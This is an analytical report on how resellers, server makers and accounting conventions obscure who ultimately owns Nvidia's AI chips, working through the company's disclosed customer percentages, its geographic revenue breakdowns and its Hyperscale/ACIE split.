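# How resellers and server makers obscure who owns AI chips

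## What happens to an AI chip between the chipmaker and the data centre?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips the company first sold for video games. A GPU has many small computing cores that work in parallel, and a neural network consists largely of arithmetic that can be split among them. Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Buyers install these chips by the thousand, and Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026.

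Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies that will never run the chips. Nvidia often sells to a server maker or a wholesaler, which then sells a finished machine to somebody else. Nvidia's books record only the first sale, so anyone who wants to know how many chips the eventual owner has must trace them from there using other evidence.

### The companies along the way

Nvidia designs chips and hires other companies to make them. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual filing names Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers. Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. At this stage, Nvidia pays all these companies as suppliers, so their work doesn't appear in its sales figures.

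AI chips may leave the factory in a module carrying a few GPUs, a larger subsystem or a whole rack, which is a cabinet of servers wired to work together. One liquid-cooled rack from Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. The less complete the product, the more work others must do before a data centre can use it.

End customers acquire the finished systems to use or rent out. The biggest are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The first four were setting aside a total of about $725 billion for AI in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI computing power, lists dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Ordinary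 companies, AI developers and national laboratories also buy chips.

The intermediaries between the chipmaker and the data centre are server makers, distributors and system integrators. Server makers build chips into servers or racks. Some are original design manufacturers (ODMs), such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build to a large buyer's order. Others are original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell under their own brands. Distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, are wholesalers that buy hardware and resell it to other resellers or to users. System integrators, such as World Wide Technology and Penguin Solutions, combine hardware and software from several suppliers into a working installation.

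Nvidia (2026), in its report for the quarter to July, distinguishes direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy its products through a direct customer. It lists cloud providers and AI model makers as examples of both, because the same kind of company can buy either way, and a hyperscaler may well do both in one year.

### The end customer buys the chips itself

A purchase is easiest for an outsider to follow when the cloud company orders from the chipmaker and hires a server maker to assemble the servers. Nvidia invoices the cloud company, which also takes title (legal ownership) to the chips, even if they go straight to the server maker's factory and no one at the cloud company sees them for weeks.

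The server maker mounts the chips, adds any other parts the order calls for, tests the result and ships it to the data centre. It then invoices the cloud company for its labour and any parts it bought itself. The server maker never owns the chips, even while they are in its building. Nvidia briefly mentions this arrangement when it says that some direct customers use their own staff or outside system integrators to complete their build.

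Here the chipmaker's direct customer is also the end customer, so a complete list of Nvidia's invoices would show who owns the chips.

### A server maker buys the chips and sells a finished rack

In the next arrangement, the hyperscaler orders racks from an ODM and the ODM buys the chips that go into them, so the chips are sold twice. Nvidia invoices the ODM and title passes to the ODM, which owns the chips for some weeks and records them as inventory. When the racks are ready, the ODM invoices the hyperscaler for the whole system, including the chips. Title then passes to the hyperscaler at a point set by the contract, such as when the racks leave the factory or when they arrive.

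The first of these sales is the one Nvidia records in its accounts. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company recognises revenue when control of a product passes to its customer, and payment is generally due shortly after delivery. In accounting, control means the power to direct how a product is used and to benefit from it, and it normally passes with legal title. Under this rule, Nvidia can record the sale before the hyperscaler has its racks.

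Quanta is an example of how closely an ODM's business can follow that of its clients. Sharma (2026), in *AI server boom, hyperscaler demand to drive sharp revenue inflection for Quanta*, reported that analysts on average expected the company's AI-server revenue to rise 132% in 2026, to NT$2.5 trillion, as it became more exposed to hyperscalers' spending cycles. This is evidence that its racks go to hyperscalers as a group, but it doesn't show how many each one receives.

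Nvidia usually knows more about where its chips are going than its invoices show. Its engineers advise cloud companies on system designs before a sale, including companies that will buy through an intermediary. Nvidia can therefore know who wants the racks even when its sales ledger lists only the ODM.

### Branded makers, distributors and further resellers

Buyers without a hyperscaler's volume or engineering staff tend to buy from branded server makers. An earlier analysis, SemiAnalysis' *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro*, put enterprises, government-backed AI projects and more than 15 neoclouds in this group. Some of these buyers are still large. The three largest it found using branded makers were CoreWeave, Tesla and xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX has since acquired. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, also reported that the server maker Gigabyte was preparing a production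 line in the United States mainly to fill a large CoreWeave order.

In a short chain, Nvidia invoices Dell, which takes ownership of the chips and then invoices the neocloud for complete servers. A longer chain might run from Nvidia to a distributor, then to a system integrator, and finally to a hospital group or a university. Each of these three sales has its own invoice, change of title and set of accounts, and the final buyer's name appears only on the last invoice.

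Nvidia has some contact with these later sellers. It pays resellers rebates as sales incentives, gives partners money for marketing, and deducts both from its revenue. Nvidia can learn something about a sale further down the chain from a rebate claim, but outsiders can see only the effect on revenue in the published accounts.

Nearly all of this is ordinary commerce. Nvidia describes server makers, integrators and distributors as partners that help it bring products to market. They assemble, stock, install and repair equipment and provide credit, which the chipmaker would otherwise have to do or pay for. Some resellers hide a buyer from the chipmaker or the authorities, but a buyer's absence from Nvidia's accounts is not evidence of this, because even in open sales Nvidia invoices whoever placed the order.

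### Buying the chips or only assembling them

A factory can do the same physical work under different contracts. Tu and Ke reported in *Foxconn navigates complex AI server trading models to maximize profitability* that Foxconn told investors in 2024 it used a "buy and sell" model for some AI servers and a "consign" model for others. Under buy and sell, the server maker buys the chips and includes them in the price of the server. Under consignment, the client supplies chips it already owns, and the server maker charges for the rest. Industry sources also mentioned "assign" and "turnkey" contracts.

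The choice affects the server maker's accounts far more than the server itself. When a server maker buys and resells GPUs, their high price raises its revenue but adds little or no profit, so its profit margin falls. If it has to pay Nvidia shortly after delivery, it must also finance the chips until its own client pays. Tu and Ke's sources said that manufacturers often cannot refuse to handle the components without turning down the order. Clients benefit because another company holds the inventory.

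Consignment remains part of the business. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn says AI server mix and consignment model will drive annual shipments* (2026) reported that executives at a May briefing expected Foxconn's AI-server shipments to more than double over the year. Foxconn's contract terms matter to the whole count because it has over 40% of the global AI-server market, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai's 2026 capex to focus on AI expansion*. If Foxconn moved a large client from buying and reselling to consignment, its revenue could fall even as more chips passed through its factories.

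The client that owns the consigned chips need not be a cloud company. Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026) lists Nvidia among the companies Foxconn builds AI servers for. A server maker can therefore work for Nvidia as a contractor and also be its customer.

Nvidia may also be taking over part of the server makers' work. Lee and Hsiao reported in *Nvidia to centralize AI server assembly with select manufacturers* a plan to concentrate assembly at Wistron, Quanta and Foxconn under tighter control. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) relayed an analyst's suggestion that Nvidia could supply its partners with "Level-10" systems, which are fully assembled servers not yet installed in a rack, starting with the Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin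 in the quarter to October 2026. If Nvidia goes as far as the analyst suggested, its own sales will include more of each rack's value. But it may still invoice a server maker, in which case the owner will be no easier to identify.

### An invented order of 1,000 chips

The order and prices in this example are invented. A US cloud company orders racks containing 1,000 AI chips from a server maker headquartered in Taiwan, for a new data centre in Texas. The server maker buys the chips from a US chipmaker for $40,000 each, $40 million in all, and takes delivery in March. It builds them into 125 servers of eight chips each and spends $9 million on other parts and labour. In June it delivers the racks to Texas and invoices the cloud company for $50 million, making a gross profit of $1 million.

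The cloud company could have bought the chips itself and paid the server maker $10 million for everything else. The same racks would stand in the same building, at the same total cost. The accounts would look like this:

| Record | Server maker buys and resells | Server maker only assembles |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's customer list | Server maker, $40 million | Cloud company, $40 million |
| Chipmaker's geographic table, by customer headquarters | Taiwan, $40 million | United States, $40 million |
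| Server maker's revenue | $50 million | $10 million |
| Server maker's gross margin | 2% | 10% |
| Cloud company's capital expenditure on the racks | $50 million | $50 million |

Only the line for capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, stays the same. But a cloud company normally publishes it as a total that also includes land, buildings and much other equipment. The $50 million would be a small part of a much larger figure, and an outsider would see no mention of the 1,000 chips.

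The public customer list is less informative than the one in the table, because Nvidia publishes only the revenue shares of its largest direct customers, without their names. Nvidia's public breakdown of revenue by country is easy to misread, because it assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be elsewhere. In the invented case, a careless reader would conclude that 1,000 chips had gone to Taiwan, though even final assembly might have happened elsewhere. Foxconn, for example, has a production campus in Texas.

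In the fiscal year ending in January 2026, Nvidia took $42.3 billion, about a fifth of its revenue, from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. It attributed an estimated 76% of the data-centre portion of that revenue to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

Adding the records together causes a different error, double counting. The chipmaker's $40 million and the server maker's $50 million add up to $90 million for racks that cost their owner $50 million, because both figures include the price of the chips. An analyst who adds up the AI revenue of companies along the chain counts the same chips again at every resale, though not at a server maker that works on consignment.

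At the end of April the chipmaker has already booked the sale, but the cloud company has received nothing. Epoch AI bases most of its ownership estimates on chipmakers' recognised revenue. It acknowledges the delay between sale and delivery but does not correct for it, and adds that installation can take further weeks or months after the hardware arrives. Because Nvidia's sales are growing so fast, the chips in transit at any moment are a noticeable fraction of all those ever sold, so counting chips sold overstates how many are in use.

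### Why the owner matters, and the unit for counting

Forecasters want to know who owns AI chips because computing power limits what a company can train and how many users it can serve. A world total doesn't show whether one company has enough chips for a very large training run or whether those chips are spread across hundreds of firms. Policymakers have related concerns about the concentration of computing power. Some also have a legal reason to look past the first buyer, because US export controls on advanced chips apply to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. Epoch AI says it tracks ownership because of AI's strategic and social consequences. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so its figures show who holds the hardware and only indirectly who uses it.

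Counting chips one by one would mislead, since a new model can do several times the work of an old one. Researchers therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia GPU that was for a time the standard chip for AI. For each type of chip the sum is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work. Epoch AI uses the "dense" rating, which excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead.

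If each chip in the invented order were rated at 2.5 times the speed of an H100, the Texas data centre would gain 2,500 H100-equivalents. To calculate that number from the accounts, a researcher would need to know both the chip model and the buyer, and neither can be worked out from $40 million of revenue. H100-equivalents also measure only rated speed, and two systems with equal ratings can perform quite differently in practice if one has less memory or slower connections between its chips.

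## What do Nvidia's accounts say about its direct buyers?

Nvidia's shares trade in the United States, so each year it files an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A short passage in each report gives the percentage of revenue that came from each of Nvidia's largest direct customers, but not their names.

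Nvidia writes this passage to comply with ASC 280, the US accounting standard on business segments. If a single customer brings in 10% or more of a company's revenue, the company must disclose that fact, the amount, and which of its segments made the sales. It doesn't have to name the customer. The rule is meant to help investors judge how much revenue the company would lose if a big customer left, and they don't need the customer's name for that.

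Companies under common control count as one customer if the seller knows they are connected. If three subsidiaries of the same parent each accounted for 4% of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia would have to report them as one customer at 12%.

### The disclosed percentages

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, so fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026. This table compares single customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue with its revenue from all customers headquartered in Taiwan. The shares come from Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 and its report for the quarter to July 2026. The dollar amounts for single customers are these percentages multiplied by total revenue, and are approximate because Nvidia rounds to whole percentages.

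| Period | Total revenue | Direct customers at 10% or more | Approximate purchases | All Taiwan-based customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | 13% | $7.9 billion | $14.9 billion (24.5%) |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | 12%, 11%, 11% | $15.7 billion, $14.4 billion, $14.4 billion | $23.6 billion (18.1%) |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | 22%, 14% | $47.5 billion, $30.2 billion | $42.3 billion (19.6%) |
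| First half of fiscal 2027 | $177.8 billion | 16%, 15%, 13% | $28.5 billion, $26.7 billion, $23.1 billion | $39.0 billion (21.9%) |
| Quarter to July 2026 alone | $96.2 billion | 16% | $15.4 billion | $27.0 billion (28.0%) |

No direct customer accounted for more than about 12% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, so the one that accounted for 22% in fiscal 2026 must have increased its purchases by at least $30 billion. That is close to a tripling, while Nvidia's total revenue grew by 65%. The company may have bought far more hardware overall, or it may be a cloud company that used to buy through server makers and began ordering directly from Nvidia. In the second case, its holdings could have grown much more slowly than its purchases from Nvidia.

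The 10% threshold also rises with Nvidia's revenue, from $6.1 billion of purchases in fiscal 2024 to $21.6 billion in fiscal 2026. A company that bought $20 billion of equipment in fiscal 2026 would not be listed, though the same purchases two years earlier would have been a third of Nvidia's revenue. Direct customers below the threshold accounted for 64% of fiscal 2026 revenue, or about $138 billion.

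Nvidia has not yet published customer percentages for the quarter to October 2026. It announced revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, but the customer figures appear in its quarterly report, the 10-Q, which was due on 4 December. That day Nvidia told the SEC that the report would be late, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks serious enough that a significant error in its accounts might go unnoticed. Nvidia said that senior managers had not reported relationships as company policy required, and that staff had not passed internal complaints to the right people. It is also re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan and any effect on its accounts.

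Nvidia has also withdrawn its earlier conclusions about its controls for fiscal 2026 and the next two quarters, according to the newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026) in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*. Nvidia's reports for those periods contain the most recent customer percentages. Nvidia said the weaknesses in its controls had not caused a misstatement in its past accounts, so the percentages stand for now, but it has not finished reviewing the Taiwan shipments.

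### Hyperscaler or server maker?

Nvidia lists seven kinds of direct customer: makers of add-in boards (mostly graphics cards), distributors, ODMs, OEMs, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators. It says its sales to the two largest in fiscal 2026 were mainly in its Compute & Networking segment, which includes the data-centre business. That makes a graphics-card maker unlikely, but any of the other six kinds would fit. Commentators often call the largest customer "Customer A" and guess at its name, usually a hyperscaler such as Microsoft or a server maker such as Foxconn, and either kind of company would be consistent with what Nvidia discloses.

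An estimate of ownership depends heavily on whether the 22% customer is a hyperscaler or a server maker. If it is a hyperscaler, one owner acquired about $47.5 billion of equipment, and perhaps more, since it may also have bought through server makers. If it is a server maker, the same equipment may have gone to dozens of owners. The list can also miss the biggest owner, because a hyperscaler that split all its orders among several server makers would not appear on it, however many chips it had.

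Readers also can't track one company from year to year in the table. The 14% customer in fiscal 2026 may be one of the 11% customers from the year before, or a company that had never reached 10%. "Customer A" in one year's press coverage may therefore be a different company from "Customer A" in the next year's.

Even if Nvidia named its direct buyers, its accounts would not show how many chips each one bought. The percentages cover everything Nvidia sells, and in fiscal 2026 networking equipment made up $31.4 billion of its $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue. Two customers that spent the same amount could have bought quite different numbers of GPUs.

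In a note on the money its customers owe, Nvidia reported that five direct customers owed 22%, 14%, 13%, 11% and 10% of a total of $63.1 billion on 26 July 2026. The largest debt was therefore about $13.9 billion. Only one direct customer made up at least 10% of revenue in that quarter, buying about $15.4 billion, and every other customer bought less than $9.6 billion. If the largest debtor was one of those others, it owed Nvidia more than it had bought all quarter, which would suggest that it had unusually long to pay.

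For some purchases, Nvidia gives customers with investment-grade credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay, to help with large data-centre projects. That description fits a hyperscaler, but it could also fit a large server maker with a good credit rating, such as Dell, so the debts only slightly narrow down who the buyers could be.

### Is Foxconn the largest buyer?

Foxconn has a large share of the AI-server market, so it is a plausible candidate for Nvidia's largest direct buyer. But it builds some of its AI servers on consignment, without buying the chips. Nvidia's figures allow a rough test of whether it is the largest buyer.

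Foxconn has its headquarters in Taiwan, so its purchases should be part of the revenue that Nvidia attributes to Taiwan. In fiscal 2026, all Taiwan-based customers together accounted for $42.3 billion, or 19.6% of revenue, while the largest direct customer accounted for 22%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 21.5% of revenue would be $46.4 billion. On these figures, the largest customer was not Foxconn or any other Taiwanese company. Customers based in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $19.7 billion, and those in all other countries outside the United States for $4.3 billion. Only the US total, $149.6 billion, was large enough to include the largest customer.

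The quarter to July 2025 gives the same answer. One direct customer accounted for 23% of revenue, and all the Taiwan-based customers for 19%.

Foxconn could still be the 14% customer of fiscal 2026. It would then have made about 71% of purchases by Taiwan-based companies, and the others, including Quanta, Wistron and graphics card makers, would have bought about $12 billion combined.

The direct comparison settles nothing for fiscal 2027, because Taiwan's share has grown and the largest customer's share has shrunk. In the quarter to July 2026, Foxconn could have been the 16% customer if it made 57% of the Taiwan-based purchases. The half-year figures are more informative, although it takes some subtraction to see why:

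1. Taking the July quarter away from the half-year leaves the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia's revenue in that quarter was $81.6 billion, of which Taiwan-based customers brought in only $12.0 billion.
2. Three direct customers reached 10% over the half-year, but only one did so in the July quarter. At least two of the three must therefore have bought less than $9.6 billion each in the July quarter.
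3. Even the smallest of the three bought at least $22.2 billion over the half-year, after allowing for rounding. The two whose purchases fell below 10% must each have bought more than $12.6 billion in the April quarter.
4. That is more than all the Taiwan-based customers bought together, so neither of the two was Taiwanese. Only the US total was large enough to include them.

This assumes that Nvidia lists every direct customer above 10% for each period, as it appears to do. If so, at least two of its three largest direct customers in the half-year were American. Foxconn could be the other, and the 13% customer is the best fit. To be the largest, at 16%, Foxconn would have had to make almost all Taiwan-based purchases in the April quarter, which is unlikely because several of its Taiwanese competitors also build AI servers.

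The mix of customers that Nvidia invoices can also change quickly. Between the two quarters, revenue from Taiwan-based customers rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from US-based customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. The largest cloud and internet companies had not cut back, since the revenue that Nvidia labels "Hyperscale" rose from $43.1 billion to $48.7 billion. Some American companies may have stopped ordering from Nvidia and let Taiwanese server makers buy the chips for their racks. In that case, the chips would have the same owners even though Nvidia's direct customers had changed.

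#### How Nvidia groups subsidiaries

The test works only if Nvidia groups companies the same way in both sets of figures, and Nvidia does not say whether it does. Foxconn has subsidiaries outside Taiwan, including Foxconn Industrial Internet, a server maker listed in Shanghai. Under the 10% rule, Nvidia must add the purchases of such subsidiaries to those of the parent. But when it divides revenue by country, it might assign each subsidiary to the country of its head office. Foxconn could then be the 22% customer of fiscal 2026 even though Nvidia counted only part of its purchases under Taiwan.

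If the buyer were Foxconn, Nvidia would have to count at least $4 billion of its purchases outside Taiwan, even if no other Taiwanese company had bought anything. If Foxconn made half of the purchases that Nvidia attributes to Taiwan, the amount counted elsewhere would be about $26 billion. That is more than all the revenue attributed to China, so some would have to be counted under the United States, where Foxconn also has operations. This is possible, but the buyer is still more likely to be an American company.

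An American company could be a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, or a distributor, such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, rather than a hyperscaler. The test suggests that Foxconn was probably not the largest direct customer in fiscal 2026, but it cannot distinguish a company that keeps its chips from one that resells them.

### Billing address, delivery address and headquarters

Nvidia's revenue by country depends heavily on which address it uses to assign each sale. Suppose an American cloud company has Nvidia send the invoice to its purchasing office in Singapore and the hardware to its data centre in Malaysia. The sale counts toward Singapore by billing location, Malaysia by shipping location and the United States by headquarters. If a server maker buys the chips instead, all three addresses may be the server maker's, and they may have no connection to the eventual owner.

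Until the autumn of 2025, Nvidia broke down its revenue by customers' billing location, which could mislead readers about where its products went. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore were worth less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and almost always had the products sent elsewhere.

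In the quarter to October 2025 Nvidia changed to the location of the customer's headquarters, which it believed gave a better picture of where its revenue came from. It also recalculated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for fiscal 2025:

| Country or region | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
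| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "Other" |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Total | $130.5 billion | $130.5 billion |

Singapore and "Other" together lost $27.2 billion, while the United States gained $16.2 billion, China $7.9 billion and Taiwan $3.0 billion. These are net changes, so they do not prove that any particular Singapore invoice belonged to an American or a Chinese company. Companies with headquarters in Singapore were minor direct customers, since all of their purchases now fall within the $4.4 billion under "Other", about 3% of revenue.

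The removal of Singapore from the breakdown has since attracted attention. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an AFP article in The New Indian Express, relayed reports that the SEC had begun an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Questions about Nvidia's disclosures had grown along with scrutiny of a Singapore-based company that US authorities had investigated over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. The inquiry could end without charges, and it was unclear whether it was related to the change of method.

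The new method makes it easier to work out who owns the chips when companies buy for themselves, because a hyperscaler's purchases now count under its home country even if an office abroad receives the invoice. It can make this harder when server makers are the buyers. If a Taiwanese company's American subsidiary bought chips for racks that were going to an American cloud company, the old method would have placed the sale in the United States, where the owner was. The new method may place it in Taiwan, and neither method records where the chips went.

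### What the 76% footnote adds

In a footnote to its fiscal 2026 figures, Nvidia estimates that American and European end customers accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers. The estimate gives a partial picture of the end customers behind the server makers that Nvidia invoiced.

If all $42.3 billion of the revenue from Taiwan-based customers came from data-centre products, the 76% attributed to American and European end customers would be $32.2 billion. That would leave $10.2 billion for end customers in the rest of the world, including Taiwan.

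The true amount to move is probably smaller, because Taiwan is also home to large makers of graphics cards, such as Asus and MSI, and the 76% does not apply to gaming products. Nvidia does not publish the data-centre part of its Taiwan revenue, but its worldwide revenue from everything except data centres was $22.2 billion. Even if Taiwan-based customers had bought all of those other products, they would still have bought $20.1 billion of data-centre products, and 76% of that is $15.3 billion. The amount to move is therefore between about $15 billion and $32 billion. By the same reasoning, between about $5 billion and $10 billion of the Taiwan data-centre revenue belongs to end customers outside the United States and Europe.

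The $149.6 billion that Nvidia received from US-based customers includes sales to American server makers and distributors, which have customers all over the world. The footnote has no matching estimate for these companies. It corrects at most a fifth of Nvidia's revenue and leaves the much larger US total unchanged. Adding the $32.2 billion to the US total therefore doesn't show that American and European companies ended up with 84% of what Nvidia sold.

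The footnote also gives no separate figures for the United States and Europe, or for hyperscalers, neoclouds, universities and banks. An American company's order would count towards the 76% even if the servers went to its data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia calls the figure an estimate and does not explain its method in the note.

Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan-based customers was $39.0 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and a further $30.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to a Taipei Times report that Second Order by TKN cites. The nine-month total of $69.3 billion is already well above the $42.3 billion for all of fiscal 2026. Nvidia gave no new percentage in the customer note of its July report. If the earlier percentage still held and all of this revenue came from data-centre products, about $52.7 billion would be attributable to American and European end customers and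 $16.6 billion to end customers elsewhere.

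## How does Nvidia work out what hyperscalers bought through others?

Nvidia says in its filings that it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources, and warns that the true amounts may differ.

A server maker may name the project on its purchase order. A rack's specification can also point to the buyer, because hyperscalers often want their own layout, cooling or network cards, and Nvidia's engineers may already have advised the hyperscaler on the design. Nvidia's estimates are therefore probably most accurate for racks that an ODM builds to one hyperscaler's design, and least accurate for standard servers that a distributor buys for stock, since there may not yet be an end customer to identify.

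Orders that serve several clients are another likely source of error. Suppose a server maker orders 10,000 GPUs and tells Nvidia that 7,000 are for a hyperscaler and 3,000 for a neocloud. The hyperscaler's building then runs late, and the server maker sends 4,000 of the hyperscaler's GPUs to the neocloud instead. Nvidia's estimate for the hyperscaler would then be more than twice the number it received. Nvidia doesn't say whether it corrects its estimates in such cases. It also doesn't publish the orders, its rule for dividing a shared order, or a margin of error, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

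### The 19% customer of fiscal 2024

In its annual report for fiscal 2024, Nvidia estimated that one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of its revenue, or roughly $11.6 billion. This customer bought mainly through system integrators and distributors, including a direct customer that accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia did not name either company.

Adding the two percentages would count some of the same chips twice. But even if the 13% customer had resold everything to the 19% customer, the 19% customer must have got chips worth another 6% of Nvidia's revenue, about $3.7 billion, by other routes. No other direct customer reached 10%, so an investor who looked only at direct customers would have thought the largest buyer accounted for 13% of revenue, when one end customer accounted for 19%.

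Microsoft is the obvious guess. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg analysts who put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue at 19%, and a report in The Information that Microsoft was Nvidia's biggest customer in 2024. The 19% matches Nvidia's own disclosure, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysts may have based their estimate on that disclosure.

### Shares given on earnings calls

Nvidia has more often given figures for groups of customers. After most quarters in 2024 and 2025, it told investors what share of data-centre revenue came from big cloud companies, but it did not always mean the same group. Epoch AI collected these statements and inferred which companies each one covered:

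| Quarter ending | Share of data-centre revenue | Nvidia's term | Companies probably covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Roughly 45% | Cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | Just under 50% | Large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
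| July 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2026 | Slightly over 50% | Hyperscalers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta |

The difference between the two groups is Meta, which buys huge numbers of AI chips but is not a large cloud provider. If four companies had half of the revenue in July 2025 and five had only slightly more than half in January 2026, the original four's share must have fallen, even though the combined percentage barely changed. Nvidia did say its other customers led growth in the January quarter.

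Only the last group's membership is fairly certain, because Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on that call that it consisted of the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers. The July 2024 statement didn't include the word "large", so it could also have covered smaller cloud companies.

Nvidia doesn't specify in any of these statements whether the shares include chips bought through server makers. Epoch AI assumes they do. It argues that Nvidia gave the figures to show how varied its customers were, and that leaving out indirect purchases would have seriously understated Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers. It also thinks it implausible that hyperscalers bought half of Nvidia's data-centre products directly, given how much hardware passes through intermediaries. The second argument is weaker, because Nvidia's largest direct customers could well be hyperscalers.

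### Hyperscale and ACIE

In May 2026, Nvidia replaced these occasional remarks with a regular breakdown of its data-centre revenue. The Hyperscale category covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and the ACIE category covers AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises (Nvidia, 2026).

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the business had grown so large that dividing it up would help investors understand it. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Decouple Its Reputation From Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft* described the split as an attempt to prove that revenue was becoming more diverse. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum, similarly told CIO Dive that Nvidia saw diversification away from hyperscalers as "a feature of the business". Nvidia benefits if investors think it depends less on a few customers, and it decides which companies count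 as Hyperscale.

However, Nvidia's first major change to the groups went against that interest. In August, it moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and revised the earlier quarters to match. The table compares the revised series with the one Nvidia published in May. In both, ACIE is all data-centre revenue outside Hyperscale.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, August version | Difference |
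|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | $10.7 billion (47%) | $10.9 billion (48%) | $0.2 billion |
| July 2024 | $26.3 billion | $10.6 billion (40%) | $13.4 billion (51%) | $2.8 billion |
| October 2024 | $30.8 billion | $13.4 billion (44%) | $15.6 billion (51%) | $2.2 billion |
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | $19.1 billion (54%) | $19.9 billion (56%) | $0.9 billion |
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $17.6 billion (45%) | $22.3 billion (57%) | $4.7 billion |
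| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $23.9 billion (58%) | $24.2 billion (59%) | $0.3 billion |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $30.3 billion (59%) | $35.1 billion (69%) | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $33.8 billion (54%) | $42.2 billion (68%) | $8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $37.9 billion (50%) | $43.1 billion (57%) | $5.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | Not published | $48.7 billion (55%) | Unknown |
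| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | Not published | $60.1 billion (56%) | Unknown |

The October 2026 split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. It lists ACIE revenue of $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier. That growth rate is consistent with the August version's figure for October 2025, so Nvidia seems to have kept the same grouping.

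Reclassifying one company raised Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026 from 55% to 64%. It also changed whether Hyperscale or ACIE grew more between the October 2025 and January 2026 quarters. In the May version of the figures, ACIE grew by $7.6 billion and Hyperscale by $3.5 billion, consistent with Nvidia's remark that other customers had led growth. In the August version, Hyperscale grew by $7.1 billion and ACIE by $4.0 billion.

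Quarterly shares can also shift more than Nvidia expects. In August, Kress forecast that ACIE would drive most of the growth in the October quarter, but hyperscale grew by $11.4 billion and ACIE by $7.2 billion.

### Which company did Nvidia move?

If the August revision changed nothing else, the last column of the table shows one customer's purchases over nine quarters, which total $29.5 billion. In the January 2026 quarter, the customer accounted for about 12% of Nvidia's total revenue. Its purchases varied sharply, falling from $4.7 billion in one quarter to $0.3 billion in the next and then rising to $4.8 billion.

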